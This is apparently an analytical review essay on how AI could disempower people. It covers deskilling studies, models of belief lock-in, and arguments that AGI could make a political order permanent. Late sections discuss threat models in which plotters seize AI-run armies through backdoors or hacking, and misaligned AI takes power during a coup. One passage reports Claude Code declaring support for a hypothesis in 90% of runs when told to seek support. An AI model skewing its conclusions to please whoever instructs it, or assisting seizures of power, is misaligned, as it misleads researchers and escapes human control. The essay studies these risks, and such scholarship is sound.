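A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and measured how often they found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

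| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Skills may therefore dip while people use AI and recover once they stop. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI much, since they found no more with it than without it.

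The Norwegian result is also consistent with a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28% to about 23%. Two of the less experienced doctors did only 14 and 17 colonoscopies in the last period. AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors and reported that AI in early training improved the quality of their later colonoscopies.

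All these doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves. The tax office, by contrast, stops giving people cases to practise on and then stops training them. An experienced officer may recover a rusty skill within months, but a recruit who has never assessed a return would have to learn it from scratch.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions could pass a point after which they would never pay to rebuild the skills needed to take decisions back from AI. They keep moving experts from long-term work to emergencies, the experts leave, and hiring replacements competes for funding with AI that already does the job. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach this point after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. These figures are only illustrative, because the simulation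 uses assumed rates of decline rather than measured ones. An emergency might also have the opposite effect and persuade a government to pay whatever rebuilding costs.

### How might losses spread?

Losing one tax office to AI would not disempower humanity, but Kulveit and colleagues' fifth premise is that such losses can lead to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so change laws and public attitudes in ways that let them replace more people. AI companions and AI-written news could also change what people want from politics, even without narrowing the range of their opinions.

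Attempts to repair one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people who used to fund the state would depend on it. If ten companies paid most of the country's taxes, ministers would have a strong reason to please those companies, and less to fear from voters who could no longer strike or withhold taxes.

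### Would voters and owners still be in charge?

One objection is that people would keep their legal powers. Voters could elect a government that promised to restore human assessors, and shareholders could tell a company to hire people again. Two recent cases offer some support. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income from annual tax records and automatically demanded money back. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about A$720 million. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal.

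Neither scheme used anything like today's AI, and both harmed people for years before governments stopped them. But lawyers, journalists and officials could work through individual cases and show what had gone wrong. The objection is strong as long as enough people can do that. In the tax office's last stage, a court could still order a human review, but nobody there would be able to carry it out.

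A shareholder who makes a company employ people for work its rivals give to AI may lose money. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an essay by Beren Millidge, which argues that owning property does not guarantee lasting power. England's landed aristocrats lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, although they started with far more wealth.

### Could AI strengthen citizens instead?

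AI could also help taxpayers. Someone who could never afford an accountant might use an AI adviser to check a tax assessment line by line and write an appeal. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI "delegates" that represent people's interests and can keep up with automated institutions.

Advisers like these could catch errors that no human would have time to find, so they are a serious reply to the fourth premise. But they could also speed up delegation. If they made an office's appeals jump from 20,000 a year to 200,000, the quickest way to cope would be to automate the handling of appeals. The advisers would help most if they ran on a different model from the office's and a person could still make the final ruling.

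### Is this different from earlier automation?

When tax offices adopted calculators, computers and online filing, officers spent less time on arithmetic and more on difficult cases, and nobody lost control of taxation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to others, whereas AI may learn those other tasks too. Unlike a calculator, an AI system can also increasingly decide which calculations to do.

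This reply depends on how capable AI becomes. If AI does nine-tenths of an officer's work but still needs a person for the rest, the office has to keep training people, and earlier automation is a good guide. If AI can do all of the work more cheaply, earlier automation is much less reassuring. An office might also stop training people too early because it wrongly expects AI to learn to do the last tenth.

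### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that some forecasters, including Kulveit and colleagues, leave too little room for organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines from 1830. Those revolts had little lasting effect, but Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a long strike in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

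He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union, China and the United States have different institutions, so AI is likely to spread at different speeds and under different rules in each. A country that kept its human officers could then show others how to bring theirs back. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would fall behind economically and militarily.

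The critique makes a smooth, unopposed loss of control look unlikely, but does not show that the opposition would win. Strikes work because employers need workers, so they are most powerful before AI can replace the strikers. Soldiers' refusals and tax boycotts similarly lose force as AI advances. Jedlička accepts that events could follow Kulveit and colleagues' account for a long time before unrest broke out. He also says that governments might suppress it and come out stronger.

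### Which premise is weakest?

The fifth premise is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues show that power in one part of society can damage another, but one part can also correct another through the same connections. Robodebt began as a failure of the state, and courts, journalists and campaigners forced the government to end it. The premise holds only if damage spreads faster than corrections, and no one has measured either. If it is false, many institutions could still become dependent on AI, but others might still work well enough to help them recover.

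Researchers could test the fifth premise by studying what happens after automated public services fail. For each failure, they would record how long it took someone to discover it, how many officials could redo the cases by hand, who lobbied over the response, and whether the agency then restored human review or automated further. They would compare regions where AI does a large share of the work in business and the media with regions where it does little. If the premise is right, agencies in the first group should recover more slowly, even when they are no more automated than agencies in the second.

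Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that would help, including AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and its role in lobbying. Agencies could also supply evidence on the sixth premise. Each year, a tax office could have its officers assess 500 randomly chosen returns without AI, then publish how long they took and how many they got wrong. If the results got worse every year, the office would know that it was losing the ability to take its decisions back while it still had people who could teach others to do the work.

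## Does shared use of AI narrow what people believe?

Tax officers who can still work by hand will overrule an AI system only if they think it is wrong. If officers, ministers and taxpayers all formed their opinions by asking the same AI model, they might share its mistakes.

Shared use of AI could narrow and harden people's beliefs in three steps. First, AI models give everyone much the same answers. Second, people come to hold a narrower range of opinions. Third, those opinions become so firm that contrary evidence no longer shifts them, and only this third step is belief lock-in.

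AI models repeat themselves, probably more than people do. The evidence that AI narrows what people write is weaker, because experiments have found narrowing in some settings and widening in others. The evidence that AI locks in beliefs is weaker still. Lock-in has appeared only in mathematical models, and a simulation has shown only that opinions converge.

### How a view could return as evidence

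In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues describe a loop in which AI models and people learn from each other. Suppose a user suspects that a food additive is dangerous and says so to a chatbot. The developer trains the next version on conversations like this one, which makes it slightly more likely to describe the additive as dangerous. When the user asks again, the answer looks like independent confirmation, although it partly reflects the user's own suspicion. The user becomes more certain, and the next round of training includes that certainty too.

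The mathematical version has N agents, made up of one AI model and N − 1 users, who all estimate the same unknown number. At every step, each agent makes a new measurement with some random error. An agent's private estimate is the average of its own measurements, while its combined belief also includes what it has learned from others. Users learn only from the model, and the model learns from all the users. They share only their combined beliefs, so nobody can tell which part is new. The combined beliefs go wrong when

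(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

Here λ1 is the weight the model gives to each user's belief, and λ2 is the weight each user gives to the model's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and 1 means counting it as much as one's own.

With 100 users and one model, N is 101. If both weights are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. At or below the threshold, the combined beliefs are certain to converge on the true number. If both weights are any higher than 0.1, the beliefs have no chance of converging on that number, however many measurements the agents make.

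The beliefs go wrong because confidence passed back and forth between the users and the model grows faster than new evidence. Suppose there are 100 users, each starts with one unit of confidence, and both weights are 0.2. The model collects 100 × 0.2 = 20 units from them, and each user takes back 20 × 0.2 = 4. After five round trips the original unit counts as 1,024, while each new measurement still adds only one. If both weights are 0.05, the original unit shrinks to a quarter after one round trip and a sixteenth after two, so new measurements determine the outcome.

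The printed theorem uses the symbol for private estimates, apparently by mistake, since the proof is about combined beliefs. A private estimate leaves out everyone else's views, so it approaches the truth whatever happens in the loop.

The theorem guarantees an error, but the error may be small. The average of 100 independent measurements is typically off by a tenth as much as a single measurement, so users who got stuck on their first results could be nearly right. The error would be more serious if their early measurements shared a fault, perhaps because they had all read the same mistaken news report, or if the true number later changed. The theorem covers neither case, but in both the users would be too confident to respond to better evidence.

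If trust did not depend on group size, a million users would cross the threshold with weights just above 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as groups grow, so a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If the model gave a million users together only as much weight as five people, λ1 would be 0.000005 for each user, and users would have to give the model a weight above 0.2 to cross the threshold.

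The loop also depends on users treating the model as an independent source. Users could correct for this if they knew how much the model had learned from people like them. Fact-checking and AI training that does not rely on human opinion both work against the loop. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether these forces are stronger than the ones that drive it.

### From simulated people to real messages

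Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop in words. They used a small AI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, as well as the authority those people consulted. The four topics were:

- whether public discourse in the United States has become stupider since 2016
- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether the Supreme Court's Citizens United ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to US politics
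- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring

In each round, the authority combined the group's opinions into one view, and the simulated people updated theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic ended up bunched near 0.1 or 0.9.

The instructions may have pushed opinions to these extremes. They described the authority as an expert and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. The simulation also introduced no new evidence, so it could not test whether such evidence would correct the opinions.

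Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year. They analysed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users, using AI to extract more than five million concepts and arrange them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure rates messages as more diverse when two randomly chosen concepts tend to be farther apart in the tree. It covers only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

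If the loop is real, diversity should start falling faster when a model trained on newer human data replaces an old one. Qiu and colleagues looked for a sudden bend in the trend at three such version changes, because most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards all three times. But for the last GPT-3.5 update, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall, and one pointed upwards.

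The longer trends are mixed as well. Over the year, the diversity of messages to GPT-4 fell, but the diversity of messages to GPT-3.5 rose on three of the six measures, including the main one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have been finding more uses for AI. They also tracked the heaviest 1% of users individually, to check that the results did not simply reflect a change in who used the site. All six regressions for these users linked version changes to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

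Even a clear fall would not show that beliefs had changed. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may still hold the same religious beliefs. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and any of these could change what people ask. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain what caused the drops.

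### Do AI models all give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that different AI models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They also scored the similarity of pairs of answers from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (practically the same). When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average score was usually above 0.8.

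In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked these claims on new answers from 15 models and on 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They found one dominant metaphor instead of two clusters. In the shared answers, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving, alongside many rarer comparisons. The answers were still very similar, even though they did not form two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the results for time overstate how uniform the models' answers generally are.

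A bigger problem is that *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, used the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, only about 0.11, as its baseline. Two answers about time will score higher than that just because they share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*. Some excess similarity therefore remains against this stricter baseline, but much less than the original one suggested.

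Neither baseline shows how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so a model that makes the same comparison may be reflecting human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but discarded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish the "hivemind", but they do not claim to have refuted it. NoveltyBench, a separate 2025 test by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, did compare leading models with human writers and found the models significantly less diverse.

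Users can get more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for startling imagery, or told them to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

The preference for certain ideas may come from the huge collections of text on which developers first train their models. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) added a metaphor to a model's later training that compared time to a sandwich. One copy had no visible effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It took up the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven copies. Another part of the study relies on the similarity scores that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise, but this experiment counts ideas directly. If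 Fortier and colleagues are right, competition between AI companies may add little variety, because they train their models on much of the same text.

### Experiments with people

Getting the same answers from AI doesn't necessarily make people think alike, since they can ignore or react against what they read. In a 2025 experiment, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals. Indian participants' writing moved towards Western styles when they had an AI model's suggestions.

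Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found the opposite effect on ideas in another 2025 experiment, with more than 800 participants. Participants read some ideas, including ones from earlier participants, before offering one of their own. Groups that saw many AI-generated ideas produced more diverse ideas than groups that saw only human ideas, though the individual ideas were no more creative. A model that repeats itself can still add ideas that a particular group had not thought of.

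AI models can shift political opinions too. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with AI models that leaned left or right. Participants tended to move towards the model's position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. Opinions could therefore converge if both parties' supporters used the same slanted model, or move further apart if each side used a model that leaned its own way.

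Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot came closer to testing the loop itself, in a study published online in December 2024. People looked briefly at groups of faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy overall. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time, a small bias that an AI system trained on their answers amplified to about 65%. New participants who saw the system's judgements became more likely to choose "sad" themselves. But their answers did not train another system, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would have kept growing.

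### Does a shared model have to erase differences?

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, reach a less drastic result than Qiu and colleagues, using a mathematical model of writing style. In one version, each writer has a preferred style that never changes, and settles at

final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × AI model's style

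where λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. Suppose one writer uses contractions such as "don't" in 80% of the places that allow them, another in 20%, and the AI model in 50%. If λ is 0.5, the writers settle at 65% and 35%. The gap between them halves and then stays at 30 points. Retraining the AI model on their writing can change the style that attracts them both, but if they conform equally, the gap remains the same. It disappears only if λ is 1.

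The two theories differ because a writer's own preference always keeps the same share of influence in the theory of style, while in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* recycled confidence grows until a person's own measurements hardly count. The theory of style probably better describes a taste for contractions, while *The Lock-in Hypothesis* may better describe opinions about facts that few people can check.

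Thejaswi and colleagues also find that giving each writer a personalised AI model can preserve variety, but this would not necessarily prevent belief lock-in. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, one user and one model can lock in together if λ1 × λ2 is above 1, which requires at least one of them to give the other's belief more weight than its own. People across a country could then hold different beliefs that no evidence could change.

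### Would people still change their minds?

AI can also loosen firm beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, which a chatbot that echoed its users would not do.

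A direct test of belief lock-in would measure how people respond to correction. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users. Researchers could use it to give some people a chatbot that had learned from their group's opinions and give others a chatbot that had not, then show everyone the same strong evidence against a shared belief. If people using the first chatbot changed their minds less, and the difference lasted after they stopped using it, that would be evidence of lock-in. If both sets of people changed their minds equally, AI might have spread the belief without entrenching it.

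### Paradigms in science

Scientists test one another's claims for a living, so if a mistaken framework survived among them for decades, that would suggest beliefs can lock in without AI. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that this is common. On this view, science resembles a walker going downhill in fog, who stops in the nearest valley although a deeper one lies beyond the next ridge. Researchers improve the methods they already know. Reviewers trained in those methods judge new ones harshly, and funders prefer projects that can show early results. Familiar mathematics, wars and powerful states also influence which theories people develop.

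In 1894 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that air circulating around a wing produces lift. Cambridge mathematicians dismissed the idea, partly because he was an outsider, while German researchers developed a similar theory into useful predictions for aircraft designers. Mabrok treats the episode as an example of how war and prestige steer science. The British eventually accepted the theory, so the episode also shows that science can escape those influences. Because the two countries had different scientific traditions, the idea could develop in Germany while Britain rejected it.

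Mabrok also suggests that turbulence may be hard to explain partly because physicists describe fluids as continuous, when they consist of molecules. But some researchers already simulate fluids as separate particles, which often handles complicated flows more naturally, so the alternative is still available. To show that physics is locked in to a worse theory, Mabrok would have to identify a better one that scientists could have reached, much as critics of QWERTY had to show that a better keyboard was worth adopting.

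Qiu and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could make established theories harder to displace if authors and reviewers relied on the same models. But AI does not always reduce the variety of scientific methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent attempted the question 20 times. OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Anthropic's Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones.

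The agents' conclusions were less reliable than their calculations. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared support rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Laboratories that gave their agents the same biased instruction could therefore all publish the same wrong conclusion, even if they used different methods.

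## Could AI make a political order permanent?

British scientists accepted Lanchester's theory of the wing after researchers in Germany had been free to develop it. Under a world government, there would be no other country where people could prove the government wrong. It would still face ageing leaders, possible mutinies and disputes over what its founders meant, and problems like these have ended or transformed every old regime so far.

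*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could solve them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists:

1. An institution could store detailed values for a very long time without losing any information.
2. It could build AI systems that pursue those values competently and faithfully.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years.

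These claims are about whether AI could make a political order permanent, not whether anyone is likely to use it that way.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storage and defence solid. They are somewhat less certain that AI would stay faithful, because they cannot rule out every way its goals might change. They are especially confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, since it could keep itself stable by giving up growth and new technology. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel, and could bring contact with aliens or unforeseen physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

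To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime needs an average risk of ending of about 0.00007% a year, or one in 1.4 million. At a risk of 1% a year, it has an even chance of lasting only 69 years. Natural disasters alone might push the risk above one in 1.4 million. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years is about 37%. They argue, however, that an institution run by AI would be hardier than people. Germs could not infect it, and nuclear power or stored energy could keep it running while dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked out the sun.

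### How copies protect a constitution

Suppose a constitution contains one yes-or-no entry, such as whether the ruler may dissolve parliament, and each stored copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening in a year if the errors are independent. With five copies, the chance is about 0.001%. If the keepers correct every copy to match the majority at the end of each year, seven copies give the entry a 71% chance of surviving a million years. Each further pair of copies cuts the risk about thirtyfold, so a long text needs only a few more copies than a short one.

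The same method protects calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the next step starts from the most common result. The number of machines needed per step grows slowly with the length of the calculation, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs only about twice as many as one with a million.

All this depends on the errors being independent. A fire could destroy seven copies in one building, so the keepers would spread them across continents. Distance would not help against an intruder who could change all seven at once. If such an attack had a 0.1% chance of succeeding each year, the entry would have an even chance of lasting about 690 years, however many copies there were.

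Text also leaves out most of what its drafters thought. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest storing minds. These could be human brains copied into software, which nobody yet knows how to do, or AGIs that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

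### What copies cannot protect

Suppose a constitution's founders promised a jury trial to every "person", and three centuries later a digital copy of a human mind asks for one. Error correction has kept the text intact, so officials read the same word the founders wrote, but they still have to decide whether it covers the digital copy.

An AI system that governs also has to keep learning, which could change its goals. New facts might not change the goals if they were stored in a separate part of the program. But people's values are mixed up with their habits and intuitions, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that an AGI's might be too. For hard cases, they propose that the institution restart the original version of an AI judge, whose goals could not have changed through use. That version would still need to learn about three centuries of changes before ruling on the digital mind,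 and someone would have to choose what to tell it.

Finnveden and colleagues propose starting many copies of the AI judge and presenting the evidence to each in a different order. If the verdict depended on the order, something would be wrong. It would also be a warning sign if an earlier version of the judge rejected a fair summary of a later version's reasoning. However, this second test cannot distinguish corruption from learning. Many judges in 1750 would have rejected a fair summary of the case for letting women vote. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could block changes that come from reflection as well as changes that nearly everyone would want to avoid.

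Majority voting is also less useful for judgements than for storage. Copies of one AI judge would share its blind spots, just as hospitals that relied on the same model would all fail on the same day. Using different models might not help much, since they often give similar answers.

An institution worried enough about new questions could avoid them entirely. It could ban the copying of minds, then the study of philosophy that might unsettle its principles, and finally all new technology. The old rules would stay clear because nothing would happen that they did not cover. This option is a large part of why it looks feasible for a political order to last millions of years, so the case for such permanence is strongest for a society that has stopped developing.

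### Four ways in which regimes have fallen

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" after 12 years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. A world government would have no neighbours to invade it. Its citizens also wouldn't see people living better in other countries, a sight that the economist Bryan Caplan thinks made Soviet party members lose faith in their system. But this argument assumes that a world government has already formed.

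**Succession.** Caplan thinks changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AGI systems need not die, and medicine might one day stop people from ageing. However, an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which *AGI and Lock-in* also cites, indicates that the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years without ageing. Both could be right, because a new leader can transform a regime even if death rarely removes the old one. Immortality would then preserve policies in the few regimes whose leaders could already survive every other threat to their rule.

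New technology can upset a political order. Farming favoured hierarchies, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such upheavals would end once nothing important was left to invent. Before then, a regime with an overwhelming lead might be able to control each invention as it appeared. But it would first have to survive the burst of AI-driven invention that gave it the lead, which could be the most disruptive period in history.

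AI could protect a regime from revolt. Loyal AI soldiers would obey the kind of orders that Soviet special forces refused in 1991, and other AI systems could watch the population. In 2022, chips with perhaps as much processing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Using that much computing to watch each of 8 billion people constantly would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, it would cost about 7% of that output. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime could manage with much less surveillance, as long as it kept people from acquiring hugely destructive weapons, building a rival power or escaping into space.

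Surveillance could also stop slower kinds of change. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI agents could obstruct legal reform. In 1960, for example, Black students in the American South sat at lunch counters reserved for white customers, and their arrests helped to turn opinion against segregation. An AI system that locked the door before they came in would have enforced the rule without arrests, leaving little for the public to see.

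### Rulers who do not die and subjects who do not object

In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adds several mechanisms that could preserve values even without an AGI enforcing a constitution, including immortality. If Stalin could have copied his mind into software in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This would have ended the succession problem but not necessarily the rivalry, because copies of a selfish person might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict, as Finnveden and colleagues point out.

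A second mechanism is the design of successors. Most future minds may be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might one day choose some of their children's. A dictator could then create subjects who sincerely approved of the regime, and would not need to spy on them. Democracies could entrench their values in the same way without meaning to. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works like this, it could end when one generation designs the next to share its morals.

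People might also learn to edit their own beliefs and desires. A zealot could choose to be certain of a religion whatever the evidence, and to want to stay that way. Wanting to stay certain matters more for lock-in, because it removes the motive to reverse the change. Social pressure could lead less extreme people to do something similar, such as make their own loyalty to a party unshakeable.

None of these technologies exists, and each would protect a regime from a different threat. Designed subjects would protect it from its own people, immortality from a change of leaders, and self-editing from leaders changing their minds, but a regime with all three could still lose a war.

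### Turning ten years into a million

A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the risk of losing power is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and keeps halving. The chance of surviving three periods is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975, or about 83%. The chance never falls below about 81%, however many periods follow. If the risk instead stays at 10%, the chance of survival falls to about 35% after ten periods and keeps falling towards zero.

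A regime can last forever only if its risk of ending keeps falling, and falls quickly enough. If the risk in each period were 10% divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the regime would still be certain to end eventually.

But a regime that eventually falls could still last a very long time. MacAskill's periods double in length, so 17 of them cover 1.3 million years. A regime with a 10% risk of falling in each period would have a 17% chance of lasting that long without ever reaching escape velocity. If every period were ten years, the same 10% risk would leave it only a 0.5% chance of lasting five centuries. Its prospects therefore depend on how the yearly risk changes, and keeping the same risk per period while the periods double assumes that the yearly risk roughly halves each time.

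Leaders can learn from the plots they survive, and AI could help them predict others. It is harder to see how they would halve the risk from threats nobody has thought of. The idea is more convincing as a description of what lock-in would require than as evidence that any government could achieve it.

MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have succeeded in creating a lasting political order. Their Constitution has helped liberal values survive for more than two centuries, and if the United States led the way to superintelligence, AI-run institutions might preserve those values much longer. John Adams wrote in 1787 that American institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years" (quoted in Assadi, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*). But the Constitution has lasted partly because Americans could amend it, as they did to forbid the slavery it originally protected.

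### Seizing power with AI

A small group might secure its first ten years in power by staging a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists three groups who might take over an automated army: foreign enemies, staff at the companies that build it, and politicians in office. They could hack into it, use a backdoor left by an insider, or put political pressure on whoever controlled it. If AI made industry grow fast enough, a leading company might build its own army.

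Coups are difficult today partly because so many people have to go along with them. Suppose a plot needs 20 unit commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. If copies of one AI model command the 20 units instead, and the model has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is 90%. Equally, a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would refuse them in every unit.

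People plotting a coup with AI would also have to trust the AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong essay by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a human coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters could not easily have other people supervise the AI while it carried out their plan, so a coup begun by one person could end with the AI in control.

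A successful coup in one country would not make the new order permanent, because other countries could still oppose it. Even a dictator of the whole world might give up power or have a change of heart. MacAskill thinks such a dictator would be less likely to do so than other rulers, because a dictator need never listen to an opposing argument. He also expects someone who seizes the world to be unusually prone to sadism and psychopathy. If he is right, a coup would be among the worst starting points for a long-lasting order.

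### Could rival powers all become permanent?

Even if no single power wins, the division of power among several could become permanent if defence were much easier than attack, a condition known as defence-dominance. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways round them. If there were nothing left to invent, attackers might never find a way round the existing defences.

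MacAskill thinks a permanent political order is most plausible in space. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and defenders could surround a star system with dust, which would destroy anything that hit it at close to the speed of light. The first owners of each system might then keep it for as long as they liked. If systems belonged to whoever claimed them first, the leading powers at the time of settlement would own nearly everything, while an auction would favour whoever was richest.

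Space settlement could begin soon after AI transformed industry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that sending a one-kilogram probe towards each of 10 billion reachable galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. That figure covers only the minimum energy needed to accelerate the probes. Building a probe that could slow down on arrival and construct an industry there would be much harder.

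The claim that defenders would have the military advantage in space rests on little research. MacAskill and Moorhouse say in a footnote that they know of no standard discussion of it, and that popular portrayals suggest attackers would have the advantage. A commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith guessed that the claim was perhaps 80% likely to be true. Even if it is true, it would fix only who owned each star system, not how the owners governed. Settlements that could not conquer one another might keep different political orders, and each could still have a revolution.

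### Would competition keep changing the winners?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) that immortality does not give anyone control of the world. He notes that biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly objected that if several undying institutions with different values fought one another, natural selection might decide what survived, whatever their founders had wanted.

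Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming. In the same way, digital minds that cared only about work might displace those that also wanted leisure.

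Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future, in which competition goes uncontrolled: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If that future is certain without any of them, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail to appear. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, must put that probability at 12.5% or higher. The same conditions would also let a regime last, so a world that escapes uncontrolled competition becomes more exposed to deliberate lock-in.

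Competition could also lead to lock-in. Hanson points out that in a stable universe, it could eventually settle on whichever values compete best. That outcome would be as fixed as a dictator's constitution, though nobody would have planned it.

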